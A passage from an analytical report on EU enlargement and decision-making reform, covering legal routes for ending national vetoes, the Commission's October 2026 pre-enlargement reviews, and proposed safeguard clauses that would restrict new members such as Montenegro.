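| Five-country presidencies | Not adopted; groups of three continue |
| Smaller or two-level Commission | Smaller college under discussion, not adopted |
| Four-fifths majority and automatic sanctions under Article 7 | Not adopted |
| Larger budget | Under negotiation |
| Five-year MFF | Not adopted; the next one covers 2028–2034 |
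| Common debt | Used again for Ukraine, without a permanent scheme |
| Associate membership | Not adopted |
| "Regatta" | Followed in practice, with Montenegro ahead |
| Readiness by 2030 | A Commission ambition for enlargement, without an agreed reform plan |

According to European Newsroom, the common debt is market borrowing to finance a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027, which EU leaders approved in December 2025. On the budget, governments may do the opposite of what the group wanted for the candidates. The New Union Post reported in October 2026 that the Council's latest negotiating text drastically cut the money for enlargement and external action.

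The 2030 target has lasted better for the candidates' preparations than for the EU's own. In November 2025 the Commission was aiming for 30 members by the end of the decade but did not mention the internal reforms this would need, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission advocates a Union of 30 members by 2030*. The Commission postponed its own reform paper, which it had planned to publish the same day. One of its officials said the following week that reform was third in urgency, after defence and the next long-term budget (The New Union Post, 2025).

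The paper appeared on 6 October 2026, three years after the Group of Twelve asked governments to begin "with no further delay". The leaders discussed it on 15 October. According to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026), they agreed that both the EU and its future members must be ready at the time of accession, as the group had argued. They only "took note" of the Commission's proposals.

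## How the rules can be changed and why they have not been

The member states have several legal routes for changing how the EU makes decisions. A few organisational changes, such as to the rota of Council presidencies, need only a majority. Removing a veto requires the agreement of every government that holds it, and most routes also let national parliaments block the change.

### Passerelle clauses

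In its May 2026 reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on the institutional consequences*, the European Commission counts eight passerelle clauses, which move subjects from unanimity to QMV. Two are general, and the other six cover foreign policy, cross-border family law, social policy, the environment, the MFF and enhanced cooperation.

The general clause on voting works like this:

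1. The European Council starts the process and notifies every national parliament.
2. Each parliament has six months to object. A single objection ends the attempt.
3. The European Parliament must consent, by a majority of all its members (361 of 720).
4. The European Council adopts the decision unanimously.

Any of 55 bodies can therefore stop it: 27 governments, 27 national parliaments and the European Parliament. The foreign-policy clause needs only a unanimous decision of the European Council. National law can add requirements to both. Since a 2009 ruling by Germany's constitutional court, for example, the chancellor has needed the national parliament's approval before agreeing to use either clause.

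Taxation has no passerelle clause of its own, so ending the veto there requires the general one. This makes it legally easier to end the veto on sanctions than on measures against tax fraud, although the Commission usually recommends ending both together.

Passerelle clauses cannot remove some vetoes, including those on admitting members, amending the treaties, raising the EU's own revenue, decisions with military implications and the Article 7 procedure. Removing these vetoes requires treaty change.

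### Amending the treaties

The ordinary procedure can change anything in the treaties:

1. A government, the European Parliament or the Commission proposes amendments.
2. The leaders decide by simple majority (14 of 27) whether to examine them.
3. A Convention of national and European parliamentarians, governments and the Commission agrees on a recommendation. For small changes the leaders can skip this step if the European Parliament consents.
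4. The governments negotiate the final text, which all of them must accept.
5. Every member ratifies it, through its parliament or a referendum.

If 22 members have ratified the amendments after two years and the others are having difficulty doing so, the leaders discuss what to do, but they cannot bring the amendments into force until the others ratify them.

The majority vote at step 2 mattered at Milan in June 1985, when the Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, called a vote on whether to open negotiations on a new treaty. The United Kingdom, Denmark and Greece voted against and lost. All three later signed and ratified the resulting treaty, the Single European Act, which appealed to the British because it created the single market. A majority can thus force reluctant governments to negotiate, and those governments may then find something they want in the text.

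EU leaders have not called the Convention that the European Parliament requested in June 2022. Parliament submitted detailed treaty amendments in November 2023, after approving them by only 291 votes to 274. Thirteen governments, mostly Nordic, Baltic and central European, had already signed a statement in May 2022 against "premature" attempts at treaty change. The other 14 were just enough to call a Convention, if they had all wanted one. But any of the 13 could then have rejected the outcome, and the last full attempt at treaty change took almost eight years, from the opening of the Convention in February 2002 to the entry into force of the Lisbon Treaty.

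A simplified procedure requires neither a Convention nor an intergovernmental conference, but each member still has a veto, because the European Council must decide unanimously and every member must then approve the decision under its own constitution. The procedure can amend only the part of the treaties on internal policies, such as the single market and taxation, and it cannot give the EU new powers. It therefore cannot change the definition of a qualified majority, the size of the Commission or the rules on foreign policy, which are in other parts of the treaties.

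EU leaders have used this procedure once, in March 2011, to add two sentences to the EU treaties confirming that euro members could set up a permanent rescue fund. Although nobody was seriously opposed, the amendment did not enter into force until May 2013.

### Reform inside an accession treaty

Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union allows an accession treaty to include the "adjustments" to the EU treaties that an admission "entails". Every existing member must ratify the accession treaty anyway, so including reforms in it would save a separate round of ratification. A government that disliked a reform but badly wanted Ukraine in the EU would also be unable to reject the reform without blocking Ukraine's accession.

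The difficulty is deciding which treaty changes an accession "entails". New seats in Parliament clearly qualify. It would be harder to argue that admitting Montenegro entails ending the veto on taxation, and somewhat easier to argue this for Ukraine. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, doubts that even the Commission's proposed safeguard clauses for new members count as an adjustment. Nor is it obvious who would enforce the limit. In 1988 the Court of Justice held that it could not annul terms the member states had agreed in an act of accession, so a challenge might be more likely to succeed in a national constitutional court.

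Combining accession and treaty amendments in a single treaty also carries a political risk, because the treaty could face a popular vote in both France and Ireland. France's referendum rule covers accession treaties but not ordinary treaty amendments, while Ireland has held referendums on major amendments but not on accessions. Voters who objected to either the accession or the amendments would have a reason to reject the whole treaty.

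Another idea is a framework treaty for enlargement, which the Group of Twelve included among its options for treaty change. Governments would settle the seats, votes and main reforms for all the expected newcomers in a single negotiation, so each accession treaty could be short.

The Treaty of Nice did part of this. In a declaration attached to it, the then 15 members fixed the votes and seats that each of 12 future members would get, and the accession treaties later put them into law. Nice was an ordinary treaty amendment, and a new framework treaty would probably have to be one too if governments agreed it before any particular admission "entailed" it. The new treaty would reduce the number of negotiations, but every member could still veto it.

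### Going ahead without everyone

Enhanced cooperation lets at least nine members adopt EU laws that bind only themselves. Outside foreign policy, the Council can authorise it by qualified majority with the European Parliament's consent, so no single government can block it. The participants can then use the passerelle clause for enhanced cooperation to switch to majority voting among themselves, without the other members' agreement. No other treaty provision comes as close to a way around the veto, but enhanced cooperation works only for policies that make sense without every member taking part.

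The participants also have to agree with one another. In January 2013, 11 members got permission to create a common tax on financial transactions, but they never switched to majority voting or agreed on the tax. The procedure worked better for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine in December 2025, when leaders used it to exempt Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia from sharing the cost.

If enhanced cooperation is unavailable, willing governments can sign a separate treaty under international law. They did this after the United Kingdom refused in December 2011 to let the others write stricter budget rules into the EU treaties. Twenty-five states signed the new treaty the following March. It took effect once 12 of the 17 euro members had ratified it, so no single parliament could block it. But such a treaty must respect EU law and cannot change how the Council votes or who sits in the Commission.

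| Route | What it can change | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| General passerelle clause | Voting rules in most policies, except defence | Any government or national parliament; the European Parliament |
| Foreign-policy passerelle clause | Voting on foreign policy, except military matters | Any government |
| Ordinary amendment | Anything | Any government at signing; any national parliament, or voters, at ratification |
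| Simplified amendment | Rules on internal policies, without new EU powers | Any government; any national parliament |
| Accession treaty | Adjustments that the admission entails | Any government or national parliament; the European Parliament; the applicant; voters in some countries |
| Framework treaty for enlargement | Institutions for several admissions at once | The same as for an ordinary amendment, if it is one |
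| Enhanced cooperation | Laws for the participants only | Outside foreign policy, the European Parliament; in foreign policy, any government |
| Separate treaty | Duties among its signatories, within EU law | Nobody, unless the signatories require everyone to ratify |

### Why the veto protects itself

Member states can end the unanimity rule only by unanimous agreement, so a government that expects to use its veto can block the change. Even a government that would gain from majority voting has a reason to withhold its consent, because the others may offer it something in return.

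The change is also hard to undo. The treaties contain no procedure for moving a subject back from QMV to unanimity, so a government that regretted the switch would need a treaty amendment, which any other member could block. A government that gives up its veto on tax in exchange for concessions today must accept any tax laws that future majorities pass, so even ministers who rarely use a veto may want to keep it in case they need it later.

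Each new member state increases the number of bodies that must agree to change the rules. Under the general passerelle clause, 57 bodies could object after Montenegro joined, and 73 could in a Union of 36 members.

Governments can agree unanimously to give up vetoes, and they did so in each of the five major treaties they signed between 1986 and 2007. They reached agreement by combining many subjects in one package, granting opt-outs, or delaying changes, as with the Lisbon Treaty's new majority rule, which did not apply until 2014. Passerelle clauses let governments deal with one subject at a time, but that gives them less to trade.

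### Attempts to use the clauses

Governments have used a passerelle clause for an important subject once, under the treaties that preceded Lisbon. In December 2004, all 25 governments, including the ten that had joined that May, agreed to move most decisions on asylum and border control to majority voting from January 2005.

Conditions were unusually favourable. The Treaty of Amsterdam had required the Council to take such a decision after a five-year transition, so ministers would have had to justify not acting. The United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark had opt-outs, and legal migration, the most sensitive subject for some of the others, stayed under unanimity. The decision is still good evidence that new members will not always insist on keeping a veto they have just acquired.

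In 2006 the Commission and Finland, which then chaired the Council, tried to move police cooperation and criminal justice to majority voting, but several governments refused. Most of that field moved only three years later, with the Lisbon Treaty, as part of a larger bargain that included opt-outs.

The members have used none of the eight present clauses since they took effect in 2009. The Commission made its main attempt in four papers of 2018 and 2019. For foreign policy it suggested starting with sanctions, statements on human rights and civilian missions. Others dealt with social policy and with energy and climate. The paper on tax set out four stages:

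1. cooperation against tax fraud and evasion;
2. taxes that serve other goals, such as protecting the climate;
3. fields where the EU already has common rules, such as value-added tax;
4. large projects, such as a common base for taxing companies, by the end of 2025.

The European Commission says the proposals "have not been taken forward". They do not seem to have reached a vote, so there is no record of who would have blocked them, though the main opponents of majority voting on tax and foreign policy were well known.

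The Commission also had little power to force a decision. It can formally propose using the clauses for family law, social policy and the environment, but only the governments can start the process for foreign policy, taxation or the budget. In those areas, they can avoid the question without having to reject a proposal.

Support for QMV has grown since 2023, when nine governments formed a group to promote it. Steven Blockmans, in *A wider European Union must also be a deeper one*, writes that two-thirds of member states, or about 18, now call themselves "friends of QMV". That would be enough states to pass an ordinary law, but using a passerelle clause requires all 27.

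Governments have found ways to act despite the veto. A member can "constructively abstain" from a foreign-policy decision, which lets the others proceed without obliging the abstainer to take part. Hungary did this in 2022 when the EU set up a training mission for Ukrainian soldiers. But a government that wants to stop a policy, or to win concessions in return for allowing it, will not abstain.

A bolder method is to act under a different legal basis that doesn't require unanimity. The EU used to need a unanimous vote every six months to renew its freeze on Russia's central-bank reserves. In December 2025, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia, governments made the freeze indefinite under an article on economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority. This removed a dangerous veto without a passerelle clause, but few subjects can plausibly count as an economic emergency,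 and an outvoted government can challenge the choice of legal basis in court.

### From Granada to the Commission's reply

EU leaders have agreed several times that the EU must reform. At an informal summit in Granada on 6 October 2023, they called enlargement "a geo-strategic investment in peace, security, stability and prosperity", according to Ukrinform's *EU enlargement investment in peace, stability*. They also accepted that the EU should reform in parallel with faster reforms in the candidate countries. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised a series of "pre-enlargement policy reviews" the month before.

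The European Commission made a start in March 2024 with a paper that its *Legal provisions of COM(2024)146* (2024) describes as a contribution to a roadmap the leaders wanted by that summer. The paper looked at four areas (values, policies, budget and governance) and argued that governments could use passerelle clauses safely if they combined them with protections for strategic national interests.

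The roadmap of 27 June 2024 was mostly a timetable for further study. According to the European Parliament, the leaders asked the Commission to review the same four areas in depth in 2025, and said reform should advance in parallel with enlargement. They did not choose any reforms or set a date for adopting them.

In its resolution of 22 October 2025, Parliament preferred that reforms come before the candidates join, and warned that "ad hoc solutions" could be only temporary. It wanted governments to use the flexibility in the present treaties and to make "targeted" amendments. The resolution overstates the historical case for reform. One paragraph claims that reform preceded or accompanied every past enlargement, but the preamble's "often" is more accurate.

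The Commission's reply of May 2026 separates what governments can do now from what needs treaty change:

| Parliament's request | The Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| Use the passerelle clauses | Agreed, but in most fields governments must start the process |
| Redefine the qualified majority | Needs treaty change |
| Adapt the size of the Commission | A decision for the European Council, possible under the treaties |
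| End unanimity in the Article 7 procedure and set deadlines | The Council organises the procedure; some of the suggestions need treaty change |
| Let Parliament propose laws generally | Needs treaty change |
| Revise the MFF when a country joins | Already in the Commission's budget proposal |

The Commission said its coming reviews would concentrate on what could already be done and on areas where "a broad consensus is emerging". This made governments more likely to adopt something, but it also meant passing over reforms they disagreed about, and vetoes matter most on subjects where governments disagree.

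By then the reviews were late, officially because defence and the long-term budget were more urgent. The European Policy Centre's *The EU’s enlargement file* attributes the delay to von der Leyen's reluctance to irritate governments by asking "who pays, who decides" in a Union of more than 30. Both explanations could be true. The leaders did not appear to mind the delay much. In December 2025 they "once again invited" the Commission to present the reviews, as European Western Balkans' *EU leader's summit* (2025) reports, and in June 2026 the European Council (2026) scheduled a "strategic discussion" for October.

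### The October 2026 reviews

The Commission published *Preparing for a wider Union* on 6 October 2026, three years to the day after the Granada declaration. The document is not legally binding, as The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) points out, so its proposals take effect only if governments act on them.

Its central finding is that the EU can take in more members under the existing treaties and the accession treaties. The obstacle it repeatedly mentions is practical, since both the candidates and the EU need enough administrative capacity to apply the rules, according to The Brussels Times.

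The Commission similarly found that the budget it has proposed for 2028–2034 could pay for new members and still finance existing priorities. Candidates would receive external aid until they joined, and then money from the national plans that fund farming and poorer regions.

For Ukraine, however, the Commission proposed "targeted arrangements" that would "significantly limit" both financial support and market access for sensitive farm products. The EU would help Ukraine win back its traditional export markets outside the Union. The finding that the budget can cope seems to depend partly on these limits. On Rubio and colleagues' figures, farm payments would be the largest part of Ukraine's EU funding, so reducing them is the most effective way to lower the cost of its membership. But Ukraine would have to accept the terms in its accession treaty.

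On voting, the Commission again recommended passerelle clauses for subjects including sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy. The tax proposals roughly match the first two of the four stages it set out in 2019. The Brussels Times did not list common company taxation among the subjects, although the Commission had hoped to move it to majority voting by the end of 2025. The retreat is reasonable because governments had shown no interest in the full plan, but any of the same 55 potential objectors could still block the reduced version. Majority voting on the intermediate steps of accession talks would need no passerelle clause, but every government would still have to agree to it.

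Duff had predicted in September that the Commission would repeat its "customary exhortations" and that they would not be enough. Whether or not that is fair to the whole document, the Commission's text had moved the discussion from general principles to a list of subjects on which governments could say yes or no.

The leaders did neither when they met on 15 October. They took note of the proposals and wrote that the EU should advance its own reforms, set its long-term ambitions and address questions about its priorities and capacity to act. The text quoted by Europa Press says this would strengthen the EU and "European sovereignty". The Granada declaration of 2023 had said almost exactly the same, which supports The New Union Post's view that little had changed.

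The leaders also removed two deadlines from a draft of their conclusions, one for closing Montenegro's remaining chapters before the end of the year and one for finishing its accession treaty "as soon as possible". They kept a weaker reference to Ireland's intention, as Council chair, to work towards closing the chapters if Montenegro carries out the necessary reforms.

The leaders again wrote that both sides must be ready "at the time of accession", but they set no benchmarks for the EU's readiness. If the member states ratify Montenegro's accession treaty, they will in effect be declaring the EU ready for Montenegro.

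Governments moved more quickly on a part of the Commission's paper that would bind only newcomers. *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (The New Union Post, 2026) reports that their ambassadors were discussing the proposed safeguard clauses by the end of October because Montenegro's treaty is "time-sensitive". In mid-November they were considering a shorter probation period than the Commission had suggested, according to *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (Euronews, 2026).

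The leaders' next chance to take up the voting rules is their December summit, where Blockmans expected them to adopt formal conclusions on enlargement. They could end the veto on sanctions there, because the foreign-policy clause requires neither a Commission proposal nor a European Parliament vote. All 27 leaders would have to agree, and the German chancellor would have to ask the Bundestag first.

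## Limiting the rights of new members instead of reforming

Ending a veto takes the consent of every government that holds it. A country about to join has no veto yet and badly wants an accession treaty. In 2026 several governments therefore turned to the easier option of restricting new members' rights while leaving the rules for the current 27 unchanged. Verfassungsblog wrote in September that EU leaders had "not dared to open up the dossier of institutional reform", but by late October their diplomats were discussing restrictions for Montenegro.

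*Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), by the Belgrade think tank CEP, traces the idea to the Staged Accession Model of 2023, a plan for admitting countries without waiting for the EU to reform. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, started from the same premise but worried mainly about economic risks, particularly from Ukraine. The model focused more on the rule of law.

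Earlier accession treaties also contained safeguard clauses. These covered the internal market, the economy and judicial cooperation, and applied for the first three years of membership, according to CeSPI's *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process*. They let the EU exclude a new member from part of a common policy that it could not yet apply properly, without affecting its vote.

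### Fewer voting rights from the first day

In June 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg circulated a "non-paper", an informal document that commits nobody. According to Euronews' *Five EU countries push tougher safeguards for future members* (2026), they wanted to avoid a repeat of Orbán. The five asked for a detailed discussion of "temporary, transitional restrictions on the voting rights of new member states" (quoted in Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL*). They were thinking especially of fields that require unanimity, such as enlargement, foreign and security policy and the EU's long-term budget (MFF).

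A voting limit of this kind would be part of the accession treaty and would apply from the first day without a further decision, regardless of what the new member did. The new member would presumably gain full rights automatically at the end of the transitional period, but the five governments did not suggest how long that period should last. They also left open whether a newcomer would have no vote at all or one that could not block decisions.

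If Montenegro joined the EU and objected to renewing sanctions on Russia, it could block the renewal alone under today's rules. Under the voting limit, the sanctions would be renewed as long as none of the other 27 members voted against them.

The limit would still leave newcomers with some vetoes in the fields the five governments listed. Every member has to ratify each accession treaty, so Montenegro's parliament could reject Serbia's treaty even if Montenegro's ministers had no say in Serbia's talks. To prevent that, Montenegro would have to promise in its own treaty not to obstruct later entrants, but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce the promise against a parliament.

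The non-paper also proposed a "non-regression" clause, under which a newcomer that weakened the rule of law could automatically face financial sanctions or legal action. The Court of Justice had already held in 2021, in a case about Malta's judges, that no member may reduce its protection of the rule of law after joining. The clause would add automatic penalties, but only for newcomers. The five governments also wanted to make membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, a political precondition for joining the EU. Two existing EU members, Denmark and Ireland, have stayed out of the office.

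### Votes that the others can suspend

The Commission chose a different design in its communication of 6 October 2026, which found that the EU could admit more members under the existing treaties. A new member would start with full voting rights. If it stopped respecting the EU's values during its first 15 years, the other members could suspend its vote, according to Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026). The Brussels Times reported that the Commission reserved this "institutional safeguard" for the most serious cases of backsliding. The Commission also wanted more time to use the older safeguards, which cover fields such as the internal market and justice.

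Spieker describes the institutional safeguard as an Article 7 procedure "for the late arrivals – but at a discount".

| | Institutional safeguard clause | Article 7 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | States whose accession treaty contains it | Every member |
| Trigger | A serious breach of EU values or of the duty of sincere cooperation | A serious and persistent breach of EU values |
| Decision | The other members, with a much lower threshold than under Article 7 | All the other leaders must find a breach, with Parliament's consent; the Council then suspends rights by qualified majority |
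| Period | The first 15 years of membership, as proposed | Unlimited |
| What the state can lose | Council votes and EU funds | Any rights under the treaties, including Council votes |
| Way back | Presumably a decision by the others once the breach has ended | The Council eases or lifts the sanctions by qualified majority |

Freezing funds is less novel than removing votes, because the EU can already suspend payments to any member whose breaches threaten its budget. Removing votes matters more, because no member has ever lost its vote under Article 7, which Jankovský (2024) calls dead in *Reviving ‘the Dead Provision’*.

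The majority that governments choose would determine how well the clause protects a newcomer from unfair treatment. The table below assumes that Montenegro is the 28th member and that the other 27 are deciding whether to suspend its vote.

| Majority required | States needed, out of 27 | Allies that could save Montenegro |
|---|---|---|
| All the others, as for an Article 7 finding | 27 | 1 |
| Four-fifths | 22 | 6 |
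| 72% of states with 65% of the population | 20 | 8 |
| 55% of states with 65% of the population | 15 | 13 |

In the last two rows, fewer allies could block a suspension if together they had more than 35% of the population. Every majority in the table except the first would have stopped the Polish and Hungarian governments from protecting each other. But under the lowest majority, Montenegro could lose its vote even if 12 small states thought the accusation unfounded.

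The clause also has a broader trigger than Article 7. According to *Wider Always Meant Unequal* (Díez Sánchez, 2026), it would cover breaches of "sincere cooperation", the treaty duty to help the Union carry out its tasks, as well as breaches of EU values. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, had earlier spoken of safeguards against a new member that "obstructs EU decision-making", in the words of BCSDN, a network of Balkan civil society groups. In their paper, the five governments similarly objected to behaviour that undermines "unity, mutual trust and the decision-making process".

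These words could be read strictly, to cover a government that blocks unrelated business to extract money, or loosely, to cover any newcomer that uses its veto against the others' wishes, since every veto undermines unity. If governments adopted the loose reading, the safeguard clause would work much like the voting limit, with the added disadvantage that new members could not know in advance which vetoes were allowed.

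The time limit also needs careful drafting. If a suspension ended automatically after the 15 years, a government whose voting rights were suspended in year 14 could wait for them to return. The safeguard clauses of 2004 dealt with this by letting measures continue after the third year until the new member had met its commitments.

### Adjustment and equality

Spieker doubts that the institutional safeguard counts as one of the "adjustments" that Article 49 allows in an accession treaty. Most adjustments fit a new state into an existing rule, for instance by giving it seats in Parliament. The safeguard would create a second procedure for taking away votes, one easier to use than Article 7. Governments that find Article 7 too difficult could amend it, but the amended version would apply to them as well.

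Supporters could answer that Article 49 also lets the treaty set conditions of admission, and that the clause is one such condition. The structure of past treaties slightly supports this argument. According to the Jacques Delors Institute (2026), the act that sets out the terms of an accession groups safeguard clauses with the transitional measures and treats permanent provisions separately. But none of the earlier safeguard clauses suspended a member's vote, so they are a weak precedent for this one.

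Spieker's other objection is about the equality of member states and of their citizens, which the treaties require the EU to respect. If the governments of Montenegro and an older member each took control of their country's courts in 2032, Montenegro could lose its vote by a majority decision, while the older member would keep its vote as long as it had one ally. Citizens would be affected too, because both the members of the European Parliament and their own government's ministers in the Council represent them in EU lawmaking. Montenegrins would lose their ministers' votes but still have to obey the laws the Council passed.

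Díez Sánchez replies that the Commission's plans would not create a fundamentally new legal situation. Enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between older and newer members, and the Court of Justice has endorsed some of them. In 2007, for instance, it rejected Poland's complaint about the gradual introduction of farm payments, because farming was in a very different condition in the new member states than in the old ones.

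That judgment only partly supports the Commission, because it rested on a relevant difference between the two groups of countries. The safeguard clause could be defended in a similar way, on the grounds that a new member's courts and other institutions have had less time to prove themselves. This argument has some merit, since Hungary and Poland both backslid within a dozen years of joining. But it becomes harder to maintain as the years pass, and it does not cover older members whose institutions are deteriorating.

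Another possible answer is consent, since the clause can bind only a state that has signed and ratified a treaty containing it. A government that believes in its own reforms might welcome the clause because it would make them harder for a successor to undo. But the candidates will have no say on the safeguards, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). Montenegro, which began its talks in 2012, would have to accept the text or abandon 14 years of work. It is also not obvious that a government can give up equality on behalf of its citizens if the principle exists to protect them.

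The restriction would also be temporary, which makes it easier to defend, although 15 years is five times as long as the earlier safeguards lasted. The voting limit is harder to reconcile with equality than the safeguard clause, because it would apply from the first day on the assumption that a new member is likely to cause trouble, while the clause would not affect a new member that followed the rules. However, the voting limit would do more to prevent deadlock.

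Some governments shared the concern about equality. CeSPI reported in the summer that plans to suspend funds or votes faced strong opposition for this reason. A longer wait before workers from new member states could move freely had wider support. By December, opposition to suspending votes had evidently weakened.

### Montenegro and the other candidates

Montenegro's first public concern was the test that other member states would apply. In July its ambassador asked for objective criteria (Euronews, *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says*, 2026). The request concerned the design of the safeguards and left room for agreement. The EU could meet it, for example, by allowing a suspension only after the Court of Justice had ruled against the state and the state had ignored the ruling. That would be slow, but it would make it much harder for other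 governments to punish a new member merely for disagreeing with them.

BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026), by Jovana Marović, a former European affairs minister of Montenegro, accepts that existing members need credible assurance that reforms will last, but argues that the safeguards must not create "a prolonged second-tier form of membership". Candidates had expressed much the same fear the day after the Commission published its proposal, according to Euronews' *EU hopefuls fear new safeguard plans could create second-class members* (2026).

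Gaveas (2026), in *Η Κομισιόν επιχειρεί να αλλάξει τους κανόνες της διεύρυνσης της ΕΕ*, also reported objections from Ukraine. These may have been about more than votes, since the same document proposed limiting Ukraine's farm funding.

In July the Commission wanted to avoid placing the burden of the safeguards debate on Montenegro alone, according to Euronews' *Commission prepares enlargement reform proposals to regain the initiative* (2026). Its proposal applies to all future members, but Montenegro's treaty is the first that needs wording for the safeguards. Verfassungsblog (2024) had warned that institutional changes "invented in a hurry" for Ukraine would affect every other candidate. Instead, a clause in the treaty of Montenegro, a very small country, may set the terms for Ukraine.

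At the end of October the Commission circulated another informal paper with draft legal texts for the clauses, which The New Union Post described in *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026). Governments had first asked whether the Commission's proposal was a "credible basis", a phrase The New Union Post quoted. By 19 November they were moving towards a period of ten years instead of 15, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026).

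On 7 December the EU was close to a deal that would let member states suspend a newcomer's vote, Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026) reported. The clause was still a draft and had not been agreed as part of Montenegro's accession treaty. The earlier idea of limiting newcomers' votes seems to have dropped out of the discussion, or at least the deal Euronews described was about suspending votes after serious breaches.

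### What the restrictions would and would not prevent

France, Germany and the Netherlands worried that new members "could change governments and block policies", as Hungary had done, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026). Past disputes give some idea of how often a restriction lasting 10 or 15 years would have covered such cases.

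| Episode | Years since the state joined | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia holds up Croatia's accession talks, 2008–09 | 4–5 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyprus blocks six chapters in Türkiye's talks, 2009 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary adopts a new constitution and weakens its courts, 2011–12 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Poland's government takes control of the constitutional court, 2015–16 | 11–12 | No | Yes |
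| Bulgaria vetoes the start of North Macedonia's talks, 2020 | 13 | No | Yes |
| Hungary holds up a corporate tax and a loan to Ukraine, 2022 | 18 | No | No |

The voting limit would have helped most in disputes between neighbours. Slovenia and Cyprus had not violated any of the EU's basic values, so a safeguard clause would probably not have applied to them unless governments read "sincere cooperation" very broadly. This is a good argument for the narrow version the Group of Twelve suggested, which suspends only a newcomer's vote on later enlargements.

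The safeguard clause is better suited to Hungary in 2011 and Poland in 2015, but its length matters. If it had lasted ten years instead of 15, it would have expired before the Polish government began changing the constitutional court and before the EU institutions were ready to act. The Commission began the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, more than 13 years after it joined, and Parliament began one against Hungary nine months later.

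An easier procedure might have encouraged them to start sooner. It might also have deterred the two governments, although both were willing to lose large sums of EU money. But other leaders had political reasons to leave Hungary alone in its early years of backsliding, and a lower threshold would not have removed those reasons.

Neither design would have stopped the Hungarian vetoes of 2022, which were the main inspiration for the proposals, because Hungary had by then been a member for 18 years. A clause that lasted long enough to cover such a case would make new members permanently second-class, and the objection about equality would then be very hard to answer.

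The restrictions also do not apply to existing members, several of which have blocked enlargement. Greece, a member since 1981, blocked North Macedonia's accession talks for about a decade over the country's name. France, a founding member, vetoed talks with Albania and North Macedonia in 2019. Hungary's new government, which is much friendlier to the EU than Orbán's, held up Ukraine's accession again this autumn.

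Limiting new members' voting rights would change little in the earlier model of unanimity with one persistent objector. Adding nine members lowered the share of proposals that pass from 39% to 35%. Removing their vetoes would only return it to 39%, because the persistent objector would keep its own.

Either restriction might still help get a treaty ratified. CeSPI cites observers who think stronger safeguards would reassure the countries most sceptical about enlargement, and a French or Austrian politician could point to them when voters ask about the next Orbán. For Montenegro alone that may be enough, since one more small state adds little to the risk of deadlock. Admitting Ukraine and several others would add more, and the restrictions would only postpone that risk. A ten-year voting limit would expire in about 2038 for Montenegro and in the early 2040s for Ukraine, and each would then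 have the same veto as every other member.

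## Whether reform must come before admission

Whatever limits governments place on new members' rights, they have to decide whether to change the EU's own rules before, when, or after a country joins.

### Who wants what, and in which order

Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to reform its treaties first. The New Union Post's *EU enlargement decision-making must change to avoid failure* (2026) quotes him urging the Commission to "shoulder the historic responsibility" of proposing treaty change. But Duff does not want Ukraine to wait outside until the change is complete. In March Duff proposed an "emergency landing", which would work like this:

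1. Ukraine signs an accession treaty, which takes effect provisionally while the members ratify it.
2. As a member on probation, it gets a vote but no veto in each field where it has closed the relevant chapters.
3. It gets full powers, a commissioner, a judge and elected MEPs once every member has ratified, with July 2029 as the target.

He therefore wants reform before Ukraine has a veto, which is not quite the same as wanting reform before Ukraine joins.

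France has insisted on reform first more often than any other government. In 1997 it declared, with Belgium and Italy, that stronger institutions were an indispensable condition for concluding the first accession talks with central and eastern Europe. President Nicolas Sarkozy said in June 2008 that there would be no enlargement without the Lisbon Treaty, and Emmanuel Macron took a similar line in 2018. No government now appears to demand a new treaty before any country can join.

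Steven Blockmans, of the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, argues that enlargement and reform "must advance together". He wants leaders to commit to reforming decision-making during the accession talks, because delay "will only make agreement harder under political pressure". On paper, all 27 governments have agreed with this approach since the Granada summit of 2023. France and Germany have done the most to promote it, and in June EU officials saw "some appetite" for discussing their ideas, according to The New Union Post's *EU enlargement and reforms to feature at the next European Council* (2026). Under the leaders' wording, both sides must be ready "at the time of accession". If a government held the EU to this, a candidate could not join until the Union was ready, just as if reform were required first.

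The Commission says the EU can enlarge within its existing treaties. In August the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, named some ways to make decisions easier without changing the treaties: fewer subjects with a veto, smaller institutions and more use of enhanced cooperation (European Western Balkans' *Kos presents priorities for adapting EU enlargement* (2026)). In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, again called for using the existing treaty tools (The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement gains momentum as ‘finish line’ in sight for Montenegro talks* (2026)).

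This suits the 13 governments that warned against "premature" treaty change in 2022, among them Poland, Sweden, Denmark and the three Baltic states. Two other signatories, Finland and Slovenia, were open to some reform, and a year later they joined the group promoting majority voting in foreign policy.

Hardly any government openly proposes admitting countries now and reforming later, but several have behaved as if they preferred it. Poland's government before December 2023 wanted Ukraine in the EU, and Orbán's wanted Serbia, but both opposed more majority voting. Austria has long championed the Western Balkans, yet Duff names it among the states resisting reform. Such governments may well never agree to reform after enlargement. A better argument for admitting countries first is that the Community grew from six members to twelve without any major treaty revision, as Lashyn points out.

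### The vetoes that newcomers inherit

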